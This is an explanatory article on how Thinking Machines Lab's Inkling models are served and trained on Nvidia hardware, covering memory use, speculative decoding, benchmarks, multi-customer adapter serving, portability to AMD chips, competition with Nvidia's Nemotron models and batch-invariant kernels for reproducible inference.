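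With the four-bit weights loaded, four B300s have about 560 gigabytes of memory left. They could hold 11 conversations of a million tokens each, or roughly 180 of 64,000 tokens each. If every layer used global attention, they could hold only one million-token conversation. LMSYS, whose engineers built support for Inkling into the serving program SGLang, can also store keys and values in eight bits, which roughly doubles the number of conversations that fit.

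A model may use a long conversation poorly even when it fits in memory. In vLLM's tests, Inkling found a fact hidden in a long text 99 percent of the time at lengths up to 221,000 tokens, but 81 percent of the time between 586,000 and 805,000. At 878,000 tokens, it found the fact 71 percent of the time with vLLM's software and 81 percent with the reference software.

Attention also needs to know how far apart two tokens are. Most current models rotate the vectors by an angle that depends on position. Inkling instead adds a learned correction to the score between token *i* and an earlier token *j*:

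score = α (*q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>j</sub>*) + *r<sub>i</sub>* · *P<sub>i−j</sub>*,

where *q* is the query vector of the current token, *k* is the stored key, α is a fixed factor, *r* is a further vector calculated from the current token, and *P* holds one learned vector for each distance the correction covers. Looking up these corrections one at a time slows the attention kernel down. The lab and Colfax Research, a company that writes GPU software, therefore released a kernel that works from a rearranged table. It shifts each row of corrections so that they line up with the keys, and the GPU can load them in blocks.

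The short convolutions mix each token's vector with the three before it. Hugging Face explains that they handle the most local patterns, which frees attention and the experts for other work. They need very little storage because a server keeps only three tokens' vectors at each of the four places they occur in a layer. If the main vectors have 8,192 numbers, this takes about 7 megabytes per conversation, regardless of length.

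Nvidia's catalog labels Inkling a "Mamba-hybrid", probably because of this small memory. Mamba models replace the growing cache with a running summary of fixed size. The lab's model card describes a transformer with local and global attention and doesn't mention Mamba, and LMSYS states that Inkling has no Mamba component. But SGLang stores the convolutions' data in a part of memory that its developers built for Mamba layers, and Nvidia's own setup for B200 GPUs lists a "Mamba radix cache" among its techniques. The catalog's label may have come from there.

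### Drafting several tokens at once

The arithmetic units are mostly idle while a model writes, so a server can use them to check guesses. In speculative decoding, a small, fast drafter proposes the next several tokens, and the full model checks all of them in a single pass, as if they were part of a prompt. It keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects.

Inkling's drafter uses a design called multi-token prediction, with eight extra layers. The first layer predicts a token from the full model's internal state, and each later layer uses the previous layer's prediction to predict the next token. The full model checks the eight predictions and adds one token of its own, so each round produces one to nine tokens, depending on how many predictions it accepts.

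With the right acceptance rule, drafting doesn't change what the model writes. The server accepts a drafted token with probability

min(1, *p*/*q*),

where *p* is the probability the full model gives the token and *q* is the drafter's. Suppose the drafter gives "deny" 80 percent and "pay" 20, while the full model gives them 60 and 40. The server always accepts a drafted "pay" but accepts a drafted "deny" only three times in four, and writes "pay" the fourth time. "Deny" then comes out 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent, of the time, exactly as it would without a drafter.

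On four GB200 GPUs, which have the same memory bandwidth as the GB300, vLLM generated 140 tokens per second for each user without drafting and up to 380 with it. A round produced 4.5 tokens on average, which is roughly what an 81 percent chance of accepting each guess would give. The speed rose only 2.7 times because a round takes about 11.8 milliseconds, compared with 7.1 for an ordinary step. A round takes longer because the eight drafting layers have to run one after another and because nine tokens use more experts than one does, about 49 per layer instead of 6 by the earlier formula.

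The hosting company Modal says that drafting tokens one at a time caps the speedup. It trained an alternative drafter for Inkling that drafts a whole block of tokens in one pass. Modal sells this service, but its explanation fits vLLM's numbers.

A customized model may gain less speed from drafting. The lab trained the drafting layers to predict the original Inkling's output, and fine-tuning changes that output. The acceptance rule still guarantees the output the customized model would produce without drafting, but if the drafting layers predict it less accurately, each round produces fewer tokens. An insurer that has fine-tuned the model on its own style of assessment should measure the speed on its own claims.

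### Measured speeds

Three sets of published figures show how fast Inkling runs on Blackwell GPUs. Dynamo is Nvidia's software for coordinating several copies of a model. Here, each copy runs on vLLM.

| Software and hardware | Workload | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang, 8 B200 | 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out, one request | 171 |
| vLLM, 4 GB200 | about 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 140, or 380 with drafting |
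| Dynamo, 8 GB300, both jobs on the same GPUs | agent requests, median 64,000 in and 400 out, 20 at once | 85 |
| Dynamo, 8 GB300, reading and writing on separate GPUs | same requests, 16 at once | 78 |

The rows show that each user waits longer for new tokens when a server is busy. SGLang's 171 tokens per second is for a single user with eight GPUs to themselves. With 32 simultaneous requests, the same machine read 71,700 prompt tokens per second, but each user waited tens of milliseconds for each new token instead of a few. The rows can't be used to rank the programs, because the hardware, prompts and number of simultaneous requests all differ.

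vLLM's 140 tokens per second is well below the bandwidth ceiling. Fetching 50 gigabytes takes four GB200s about 1.6 milliseconds, yet each token took 7.1. Much of the rest is waiting, since the GPUs have to combine their partial results in every layer before they can go on. The vLLM team cut the time for one such exchange from 40 microseconds to 8. If each of the 66 layers needs two, that saves 4.2 milliseconds per token. At this scale, the delay of a message between GPUs matters more than how much data the link can carry.

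Nvidia's comparison is the most useful of the three for a business, because Nvidia replayed 3,541 requests of the kind an AI agent makes. Using four GPUs for reading and four for writing worked worse than having each GPU do both, even though the two jobs strain a GPU very differently. Each GPU produced 144 tokens per second instead of 192, and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.36 seconds to 1.3.

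This happened because an agent resends its whole conversation with every step, so the server already had about 90 percent of the tokens in its KV cache. Reading therefore took only about 5 percent of the GPUs' time, and half the machines were far too many for it. Nvidia recommends separate machines for customers who need to scale the two jobs independently.

The insurer could benefit from the same caching. Its 200,000-token manual takes up 9 gigabytes in Inkling's cache, and keeping it there between claims makes the discount on cached tokens possible. When GPU memory fills up, SGLang moves older cache entries to the computer's main memory and then to disk, because loading them back takes less work than processing the text again.

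### Many customers on one base model

A customer with a fully retrained Inkling needs at least four B300s to run it, even if it answers only a few requests an hour. A hundred such customers would need at least 400 GPUs. With LoRA adapters, they could share one loaded base model, as Tinker's customers do in training.

One batch can mix requests for different adapters. A list records which adapter each token uses, so the server doesn't have to split the batch by customer. In SGLang, the GPU calculates the adapters' corrections alongside the base model's multiplication and combines the two only where the next operation needs the sum. Tokens already sorted for routing to experts don't need to be sorted again for the adapter.

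LMSYS tested adapter serving on eight B200s with prompts of 8,192 tokens, answers of 1,024 tokens and no drafting. One request with one adapter ran at 123 tokens per second. Four requests that used the same adapter ran at 384 in total, and four requests with four different adapters ran at 380. Serving four customers' models instead of one therefore reduced total throughput by 0.9 percent. Each customer got 95 tokens per second, 23 percent fewer than a single request running alone, but the GPUs produced 3.1 times as many tokens per second in total.

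LMSYS describes the speed as close to that of the base model without adapters, but gives no figure for the base model. The test also used only four adapters, so it doesn't measure performance for a service with thousands of customers, which has to keep moving adapters in and out of GPU memory and might need 32 different adapters for a batch of 32 requests.

Customers with different adapters also can't share cached keys and values, because an adapter changes the ones the model calculates. Two insurers that send the same public building code with every claim would still need separate cached copies of it.

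Sharing GPUs can save a small customer a lot of money. Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints* lists the four-bit Inkling on eight H200s at $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month if it runs continuously. At Tinker's November prices, running all 20,000 of the insurer's past claims through Inkling 2 Small would cost about $22. Inkling 2 Small is a different, smaller model, but most of the gap comes from paying by the token instead of by the hour. A customer that merges its adapter into the base weights, or retrains every weight as Cognition did, gives up this kind of sharing and needs enough traffic to keep its own GPUs busy.

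### Live conversation

The serving described so far assumes that each request ends, leaving the GPUs free for other users until the next prompt. In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab previewed a model that has no such pauses. The lab's *Interaction Models* describes a system that takes in sound, video and text continuously and can speak while it listens.

Ordinary voice assistants put a separate program in front of the model to detect when the user has stopped talking. The model receives no new input while it is answering, and it can't interrupt on its own. The lab's model, TML-Interaction-Small, divides time into 200-millisecond chunks. It repeatedly takes in one chunk of input and produces one chunk of output, which may be silence. Interruptions and overlapping speech are therefore part of the normal sequence of tokens.

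Live sessions are the hardest case for a server. A one-hour conversation contains 18,000 chunks, and each has a deadline, so the server can't wait to collect a large batch. It also can't free the GPU when nobody is talking, because the model has to keep processing audio and video. A pause in a typed chat, by contrast, uses almost no computing.

The lab changed the serving software in several ways to meet the deadlines. Standard serving programs do a lot of bookkeeping for each request, such as reserving memory. If that took 20 milliseconds, it would use a tenth of the time available for each 200-millisecond chunk. The lab's server instead keeps one sequence in GPU memory for the whole session and appends each chunk to it. The lab contributed a version of this feature to SGLang.

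The lab also changed the kernels. The usual kernel for a mixture-of-experts model sorts tokens by expert and multiplies them in blocks, which works well when each expert has many tokens. With only a few tokens per chunk, most experts have one or none, so the blocks are nearly empty. The lab's kernel instead collects the weights of the chosen experts and multiplies each by a single vector. The lab also wrote low-latency kernels for Blackwell that use NVLink's own hardware to combine partial results between GPUs. These kernels also make the results exactly reproducible. This work is the closest the lab has published to a serving system designed for an Nvidia architecture, though the lab credits only Colfax as a partner on the kernels.

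Speed also limits the model's size. TML-Interaction-Small has the same number of total and active weights as Inkling-Small, less than a third as many as the full Inkling. The lab wrote in May that its larger models were too slow for live use.

A second model makes up for some of this. When a question needs longer thought or a web search, the interaction model passes the whole conversation to a background model and keeps talking. The background model returns results in pieces, and the interaction model brings them up at a suitable moment. On BigBench Audio, a test of reasoning about spoken questions, the interaction model scored 75.7 percent alone and 96.5 percent with the background model, about level with the best slower systems.

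The lab measured a delay of 0.40 seconds, or two chunks, between the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-live took 0.57 seconds at its fastest setting, and OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 took 1.18. As jianyuh (2026) points out in *Native Interaction Models*, the small gap with Gemini shows that a turn-based system can also be quick. But such systems can't start speaking without a spoken cue. On a test the lab made, which asks for things like a breathing reminder every four seconds, its model scored 64.7 percent and GPT-realtime-2.0 scored 4.3. On questions about live video, however, the lab's model got 54.0 percent right, behind GPT-realtime-2.0 at 57.5 and a Qwen model at 59.0.

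Sound and video fill the model's context quickly, so very long sessions still need careful management, and a poor internet connection still degrades the conversation badly. The lab doesn't say how many live sessions a GPU can handle, which would largely determine the price.

In May the lab promised a limited preview within months, followed by a wider release and larger models later in 2026. No wider release appears to have followed by the end of November. Inkling and its successors produce text but not speech, and Tinker's November list doesn't include the interaction model, so customers can't yet fine-tune a live model.

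## Does designing for one chip supplier help or limit customers?

Some of the work that makes the lab's models fast would be useless on another company's chips. The kernels for live conversation use NVLink, for example, and only Nvidia's GPUs can do arithmetic directly in NVFP4. These choices give customers faster models but less freedom to run them on other chips. How much that freedom matters depends largely on whose machines they use.

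### The case for building around Nvidia

The March announcement doesn't explain why designing for Nvidia would help customers, but the reasoning presumably goes something like this:

1. Many organizations want models they can train and keep.
2. Few will adopt such models if they are slow or expensive.
3. Costs fall when developers build the software for the hardware.
4. Nvidia makes the hardware that most customers and clouds have.
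5. Building for Nvidia hardware will therefore bring customized models to more organizations.

There is some evidence of demand. Bridgewater and Cognition both trained open-weight models for their own work, and Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling's weights so that people could "make it their own". But a customer can train an adapter on Tinker and use it there without downloading it, so even if training sells well, that doesn't prove customers want to keep the result. OpenAI's retreat from self-serve fine-tuning suggests that demand has limits, though the company may have had other reasons.

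Cost is a bigger obstacle to running a model than to training one. The home insurer's supervised training pass on Inkling 2 Small costs $90, so software that halved the computing needed would save it $45, probably less than the cost of having an adjuster check the examples. Running its own copy of Inkling on eight rented H200s costs about $29,000 a month, so halving that would save about $14,500 a month.

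Of the four claims, the best supported is that tailoring software to the hardware lowers costs. For Inkling, LMSYS merged the shared experts' calculations into larger matrix multiplications, which made prompt processing 5.8 to 11.1 percent faster on a B200 server and 2.2 to 4.5 percent faster on an older H200 server. Some of the largest gains have been on chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how engineers tuned the open-weight model MiniMax M3 for AMD's MI355X after its launch, raising output from 109 to 342 tokens per second per GPU on the same chips. That increase is partly due to how slow the first version was. These gains are a reason to build for a particular chip, whether or not Nvidia makes it.

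The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia* (2026) calls Nvidia the dominant player in the market for AI agents. But "Nvidia hardware" ranges from gaming cards to 72-GPU racks, and much of the lab's published engineering is for the newest data-center machines. A company with older H200s gets only part of the benefit, and a company with no GPUs benefits only if its cloud provider passes on the savings. The argument that designing for Nvidia helps customers is therefore strongest for those who rent, including everyone on Tinker.

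### What runs on other chips

A model's weights are numbers, so any chip with enough memory can use them if somebody writes the software. When Inkling came out, LMSYS' serving program SGLang could run it on AMD's MI35X GPUs, but only in the sixteen-bit version. Nvidia customers could also use the four-bit version. AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B300 both have 288 gigabytes of memory, but an AMD customer needed about eight GPUs to run the sixteen-bit version, while an Nvidia customer could run the four-bit version on four.

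Inkling's attention needed separate code for AMD. On Nvidia GPUs, SGLang uses a modified version of FlashAttention-4, a fast kernel that doesn't run on AMD hardware. For AMD, the engineers extended a kernel written in Triton, a programming language that works on both companies' GPUs. The extended kernel adds Inkling's distance corrections while calculating each attention score. LMSYS published no AMD speeds for Inkling.

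Four-bit operation doesn't require Blackwell. FriendliAI, a hosting company, lists a four-bit version of Inkling-Small for AMD GPUs. Its developers used an AMD tool to convert the routed experts in the lab's sixteen-bit weights to MXFP4, an open format. MXFP4 uses larger groups of weights than NVFP4, and each scaling factor must be a power of two. It therefore can't use the factor of 0.02 that let NVFP4 store weights of 0.12 and 0.04 exactly. The nearest powers of two are 1/64, which is too small to represent any weight above 0.094, and 1/32, which rounds the two weights to 0.125 and 0.047.

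This conversion started from a sixteen-bit original, but the lab trained most of its second-generation weights in NVFP4, so converting them to MXFP4 would round numbers that are already coarse. An eight-bit format loses much less but takes more memory. RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small* lists the model's official four-bit version at about 393 gigabytes, with an alternative in MXFP8, an open eight-bit format. At slightly more than a byte per weight, the alternative would need roughly 610 gigabytes. Users of other chips can therefore still run the model, but the lab's choice of Nvidia's format means they need about 55 percent more memory.

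A model may also behave slightly differently after a move to another supplier's chips. Different kernels add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. The effect is usually tiny, but if the router's sixth and seventh choices of expert are nearly tied, it can swap them and send the token through a different expert. This can happen even between training and serving software on the same Nvidia GPUs. For reinforcement learning, LMSYS engineers record which experts the model used when it generated an answer and force the same choices in training. A customer that trains on Tinker and serves on AMD should at least repeat its accuracy tests on the new hardware.

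Whether switching to AMD would save money depends on the model. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* found that an MI355X produced 67 percent as many tokens per second as a B200, so AMD was cheaper per token wherever its GPU cost less than 67 percent as much to run. Compared with Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 rack, the MI355X was about five times slower, so it would have to cost a fifth as much. Most of the AMD systems in the comparison linked only four or eight GPUs and couldn't spread a model's experts across a rack.

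Later results were mixed. On the Chinese model GLM 5.3, SemiAnalysis found Nvidia up to five times cheaper per token when each user received 150 tokens per second. On Kimi K3, AMD chips running AMD's own serving software beat Nvidia's GB300 rack on performance per dollar over part of the range. A customer that can use only Nvidia hardware would miss savings like those on Kimi K3.

Some other developers make switching easier. MiniMax published its M3 model in both sixteen-bit and MXFP8 versions, and AMD had instructions ready at launch for running it on two generations of its GPUs. AMD (2026) offered similar launch-day support for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 in August. Most of the models on Tinker come from other developers, so a customer that may want to leave Nvidia later can consider how easily a base model runs on other chips before choosing it.

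### Owning a model without a data center

The home insurer is allowed to keep and change Inkling's weights, but it can't house the eight B300 GPUs that the 16-bit version needs, and few companies its size could.

One solution is a smaller model. Thinking Machines Lab says that Inkling 2 Mini takes up about 20 gigabytes, and that its researchers used it on a MacBook Pro with no internet connection to build a playable flight simulator in a few minutes. Training in an Nvidia format evidently didn't tie the model to Nvidia hardware. Unsloth's *Inkling 2 Mini* offers versions for Macs and for Nvidia and AMD machines, ranging from 9 gigabytes when compressed to 24 at full precision. RigBase's *Can my rig run Inkling 2 Mini?* (2026) collected the following speeds in the model's first week.

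| Hardware | Setup | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 9070 XT, 16 GB | Three-bit version | 20.8 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | No drafting | 59.7 |
| Apple M5 Ultra, 96 GB | With drafting | 83.4 |
| Two Nvidia RTX 3090s | Four-bit version | 137 |
| One Nvidia RTX 3090 | Modified version of the program llama.cpp | 152 |

The setups differ too much to rank the chips, but the RTX 3090, a 2020 gaming card with no hardware support for NVFP4, was about two and a half times as fast as the newer RTX 4090. For a model this small, the software and the type of compression can matter more than the chip's age.

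The lab acknowledges that small models store fewer facts than large ones. Inkling 2 Mini's design lets it reason more per token but doesn't let its weights store more facts, so the lab relies on search and other tools to supply missing facts. This approach could suit an insurer that sends the relevant passages of its manual with each claim.

Another option is a heavily compressed version of a larger model. The lab has since published the weights of Inkling 2 Small, and by 24 November users had run compressed versions at home. RigBase lists speeds of 31.6 tokens per second on an Apple M3 Ultra and 24.8 on two of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers. The two Sparks have a total of 256 gigabytes of memory, so the model's 594 billion weights can average at most 3.4 bits each, well below the precision the lab chose.

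Those speeds would be enough for a modest workload. If the insurer handled 20,000 claims a year and the model generated 1,000 tokens for each, the Apple machine would spend about half an hour a day generating text. But Tinker trains adapters with the original weights, which compression changes, so the insurer would need to test the adapter and the compressed model together.

Renting is the most practical way to run a full-size model. A company can keep its adapter and a copy of the base weights, pay a host to run them, and switch to another host if the first one drops the model. For most businesses, owning a model will probably amount to this right to switch hosts. How freely they can switch depends on how many hosts can run the model well. Software that works on several makers' chips would increase that number.

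### A second cloud with the same chips

The lab has more than one source of computing power. On 22 April 2026, six weeks after the Nvidia announcement, Google Cloud (2026) said it had signed a new agreement to supply the lab with more computing power. The two companies had worked together since 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026) cites a TechCrunch source who put the deal's value in the "single-digit billions", presumably of dollars.

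The agreement covers virtual machines based on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks, for research, frontier model training and the lab's platform. Google reported that in early tests, training and serving ran twice as fast as on the previous generation of GPUs. That figure compares two generations of hardware, so it doesn't show what joint software design adds. Nvidia said the lab was scaling Tinker on the same machines. Tinker also uses Google's database, storage and scheduling services, which the lab would have to replace if it left Google.

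The contract gives the lab another cloud provider but not another chipmaker. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and rents them to other labs. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its Claude models on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs. A lab with several suppliers can bargain on price and find capacity elsewhere when one runs short.

In return, it has to tune and test its software for every type of chip. In September 2025 Anthropic traced several weeks of degraded answers partly to faults on its TPU servers, including a compiler bug that could drop the most probable next token. Training adds to this work because it also needs gradient kernels. In LMSYS' training software for Inkling, the kernels for the short convolutions are in Triton and might need only modest changes for AMD. The kernel for the distance corrections uses CuTe, an Nvidia toolkit, so engineers would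 have to rewrite it for AMD.

A lab that released its first model in July 2026 can reasonably avoid most of this work. But porting takes more effort as a lab writes more of its software for one chip, and the agreement to design systems for Nvidia architectures will add to that software.

### Supplier, investor, partner and competitor

Nvidia sells the processors the lab uses, owns part of the lab and has promised to work with it on systems for training and serving models. Nvidia also publishes open models that compete with Inkling and has recruited the lab to help with the next generation.

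On 16 March 2026, six days after its agreement with the lab, Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition, a group that develops open models using Nvidia's cloud service. The lab was one of eight founding members, along with companies such as Mistral AI, Perplexity and Cursor. Mistral and Nvidia were to build the first base model, the basis for Nvidia's Nemotron 4 family. The other members would contribute data, tests and expertise for later training.

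Nvidia describes the lab's part only as "data collaboration", while Cursor promised performance requirements and evaluation datasets. Murati said the lab was "keen to support" the coalition's mission and mentioned Tinker, but she didn't say what data the lab would provide. In *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, Briski quotes Murati arguing more generally, on a panel that week, that large labs can't do all AI research themselves, so openness helps the science advance.

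The coalition had not released a Nemotron 4 model by the start of December. On 1 December, Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super for release in early 2027. It credited coalition members with data and expertise but did not specify in its summary what each supplied. The largest Nemotron 4 model is expected to have at least a trillion weights, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information.

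Customers looking for a base model can already choose between the two families. The table pairs models with similar numbers of active weights.

| Inkling model | Weights, total and active | Nemotron model | Weights, total and active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 975B, 41B | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B, 55B |
| Inkling-Small | 276B, 12B | Nemotron 3 Super | 120B, 12B |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4B, 3.4B | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30B, 3B |

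Nvidia's Nemotron models compete with Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling models. The lab compared Inkling-Small with Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra in its charts, and when Doubleword retired Inkling in October, it recommended Nemotron 3 Ultra as the replacement. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Nvidia published Ultra's training data and code along with its weights, which gives customers more to study and reuse. Ultra's four-bit version runs on eight H100s, according to Nvidia (2026), while the lab lists the newer H200 for Inkling. But Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes pre-training on 20 trillion tokens of text only, so an insurer that wants the model to examine photographs of water damage would have good reason to prefer Inkling.

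Nvidia can profit from either choice. The Next Platform points out that Nvidia can afford to give models away because it earns its money on the systems that run them. Turing Post sees the coalition as an attempt to get open AI development done on Nvidia's computing and tools. Nvidia therefore has good reason to help the lab and support many open models, but little reason to make them run well on AMD chips.

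The lab may not mind much which base model a customer picks either, since it earns its revenue from Tinker, which also offers Nemotron models. The two companies' interests diverge more over where customers train and run their models. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Nvidia urged companies to "own your own intelligence" at a conference in Washington in December 2026. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) promotes desktop machines on which companies can run, fine-tune and retrain open models. Delgado names Inkling 2 Mini among the new models for local use and says that customers can link several DGX Sparks to run larger models without per-token fees.

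Tinker, the lab's main product, charges by the token. Nvidia is selling an alternative and using one of the lab's free models to promote it. Customers benefit from this competition if they are content to stay on Nvidia hardware. The lab would find it harder to offer them a cheaper chip from another maker, because it relies on Nvidia for investment and for the computers due in 2027.

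## What the lab means by understandable AI

Designing for Nvidia hardware is clearly connected to speed and cost. It is harder to see how this design helps make AI "understandable", the other property the lab promises, partly because the lab has never defined the word.

People use "understanding an AI model" to mean several things, and it is possible to have any one of them without the rest. Suppose the home insurer's model turns down a water-damage claim and the customer complains. The insurer might want to know how developers train such models, run the claim again and get the same answer, examine the model's weights, or learn why the model classified this leak as seepage.

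The lab has written mostly about public knowledge of training, reproducible results and inspectable weights. In its founding statement, it said that the concentration of training knowledge in a few top laboratories limits both public debate and people's ability to use AI well, and it proposed publishing its research as a remedy. In its July 2026 essay, it gave much the same reason, writing that "the power to shape AI requires deep understanding of how it's made". *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the lab published at the end of that month, adds that every model carries the assumptions and biases of the people who trained it, and that open weights make those choices "inspectable and revisable".

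The lab has written much less about explaining why a model gave a particular answer. It came closest in May 2026, when it argued that the usual exchange of typed messages limits "how much of the model's work can be understood". It proposed live conversation, in which a person can interrupt and ask questions. This improves communication with the model but doesn't reveal what happens inside it.

### Why the same prompt can produce different answers

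*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote with colleagues in September 2025, is the lab's most detailed work on reproducibility. The programmer Simon Willison noted that it was the lab's first public output.

Language models normally choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so their answers are meant to vary somewhat. At a setting called temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token. The same prompt should then always produce the same answer, but it often doesn't.

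The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits but have the same problem. When He's team added eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders, they got 102 different results.

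A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers. Many engineers had attributed differences in a language model's answers to the GPU's parallel cores, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the lab showed that this explanation is mostly wrong. A GPU that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave the same result every time. Some kernels do let cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, but a language model doesn't normally need them to generate text.

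A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, a kernel can give each core whole rows of numbers to add. With a small batch there are fewer rows than cores, so a fast kernel splits each row among several cores and then adds their partial sums, which changes the rounding. The insurer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, even though their text never mixes with the insurer's. The lab points out that servers running on ordinary processors or Google's TPUs have the same problem.

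To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City". The two possible next tokens must have been nearly tied, so a tiny rounding difference was enough to change which one ranked first. Each later token was then generated from different preceding text.

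This variation was harmless, but it isn't always. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can change a model's answers significantly. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy. If a claim is near the border between a leak and seepage, two answers could be nearly tied, and a rounding difference could change which one the model gives.

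### Keeping additions in the same order

The lab solved this by writing "batch-invariant" kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Only three kinds of operation in the model needed changes, because the others don't add up long lists of numbers.

Normalization, which rescales each token's vector, was the easiest operation to make independent of batch size. The kernel always keeps each vector on one core, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, the lab used one kernel configuration for every batch size instead of switching to whichever was fastest. This reduced speed by about 20 percent compared with cuBLAS, Nvidia's own library.

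Attention was the hardest operation, because the order of addition also depends on how the server divides up a single conversation. Suppose the kernel works through earlier tokens in blocks of 32. If 80 tokens are in the KV cache and 48 are new, handling the two groups separately takes five blocks, three for the first and two for the second, while handling all 128 together takes four. The lab's version puts the new tokens into the cache first, so the blocks always fall in the same places.

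A long conversation also has to be split among several cores, or most of the GPU would be idle. The usual method bases the number of parts on how busy the GPU is, and might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. The lab instead fixed the size of each part at 256 tokens, so the same 1,000 tokens are always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test, a Qwen3 model with eight billion weights took 26 seconds on one GPU to write 1,000 short answers with the standard software and 55 seconds with the lab's first version. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, still about 60 percent longer than the standard software took. The lab blamed much of the slowdown on attention software that nobody had yet optimized for this use.

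The lab released the kernels, and other developers could build on them immediately. Twelve days after the lab's post, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that the SGLang serving program had a reproducible mode based on the lab's work.

Reproducibility would make it easier for the insurer to investigate a complaint. It could rerun the claim with "the pipe burst" changed to "the pipe had been dripping" and know that any new answer came from the wording, not from server traffic. The original answer could still be wrong, because a model that misclassifies seepage would reject the same valid claim every time.

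### Matching generation and training

The lab also used reproducible kernels in reinforcement learning, where one program generates the answers and another calculates how to change the weights. The simplest update formula assumes that the model in training wrote the answers, so both programs should assign the same probability to every token. They usually don't, even with identical weights, because one uses kernels built for generating text quickly and the other uses kernels built for calculating gradients.

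Engineers measure the mismatch with the KL divergence, which they can estimate as

KL ≈ average(log *p*<sub>generator</sub> − log *p*<sub>trainer</sub>),

taken over the tokens in the generated answers. If the programs agree exactly, it is zero. Small values can still matter. If the average is 0.001 per token, the differences over a 4,096-token answer add up to about 4.1, which means that the generator would typically consider the whole answer about 60 times as probable as the trainer would.

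The lab trained a Qwen model with eight billion weights on mathematics problems in three ways, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. The table compares these runs with a 2026 run in which the developers of Miles, the open-source reinforcement learning program, trained the full Inkling.

| Model | Treatment of the mismatch | KL divergence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 8B | None | Spiked around step 318 | Reward collapsed |
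| Qwen, 8B | Probability ratio in the update formula | About 0.001, with occasional spikes | Trained smoothly |
| Qwen, 8B | Exact match between the programs | 0 | Trained smoothly |
| Inkling, 975B | Similar kernels, recorded experts and a capped ratio | About 0.001 | Improved steadily |

The ratio in the second row is the same kind of correction that Tinker uses for answers from slightly outdated weights. The lab's experiment makes a good case for addressing the mismatch, but it doesn't show that an exact match trains a better model than the correction does. An exact match does make debugging easier, because engineers can rule out the mismatch as a cause when a run goes wrong, whereas a KL of 0.001 could hide a small bug.

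Miles aims for a close match, not an exact one. According to LMSYS, its developers brought the two programs closer by copying SGLang's order of addition in the short convolutions and the experts, and by using 32-bit arithmetic in the steps most sensitive to rounding. When Miles reuses the generator's choice of experts in training, it recalculates how much weight each one gets, so the router can still learn. The ratio then corrects for the remaining mismatch, and a cap keeps any one badly mismatched token from dominating an update. Another run, on geometry problems with diagrams, raised Inkling's score from about 0.54 to 0.58 with a similar KL.

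Thinking Machines Lab reported that the trainer and the generator agreed to the last bit in the interaction model it previewed in May 2026, and that the batch-invariant kernels slowed the whole system by less than 5 percent. For a while, the system was faster with them, because the lab's new kernels for combining results between GPUs had much shorter delays than the ones they replaced. For attention, the lab kept the order of addition consistent by splitting long sequences the same way when the model processes input and when it generates output. It gave the example of splitting every 4,096 tokens from the start, which it said would be efficient in both stages.

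The improvement from about 60 percent to under 5 percent is impressive, although the tests used different models and software. Outsiders can't easily check the newer figure because the lab hasn't released the interaction model's weights.

Inkling's own reinforcement learning was asynchronous, so exactly matching kernels would not have made the two programs agree fully. They would have removed the differences due to rounding, but not those due to outdated weights.

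### How much depends on Nvidia

Any chip can give reproducible results if its kernels are written to always add in the same order. The matrix multiplication kernel the lab released was written in Triton, which works on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. The low-overhead version for the interaction model relies on NVLink's switches, which add up results from several GPUs in a consistent order on Blackwell. The lab's engineers designed these kernels so that the results match even when the trainer and the generator divide the work among GPUs differently. This Nvidia-specific work reduced the overhead of reproducibility, which is possible without it.

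Concentrating on one supplier also makes it easier to match training and generation, because engineers have only one set of hardware behavior to account for if both programs run on the same type of GPU. This is the best argument that designing "training and serving systems" together, as the March agreement put it, could help make AI understandable. But the lab published its first batch-invariant kernels six months before that agreement, and it named Colfax, not Nvidia, as its partner on the later attention kernel.

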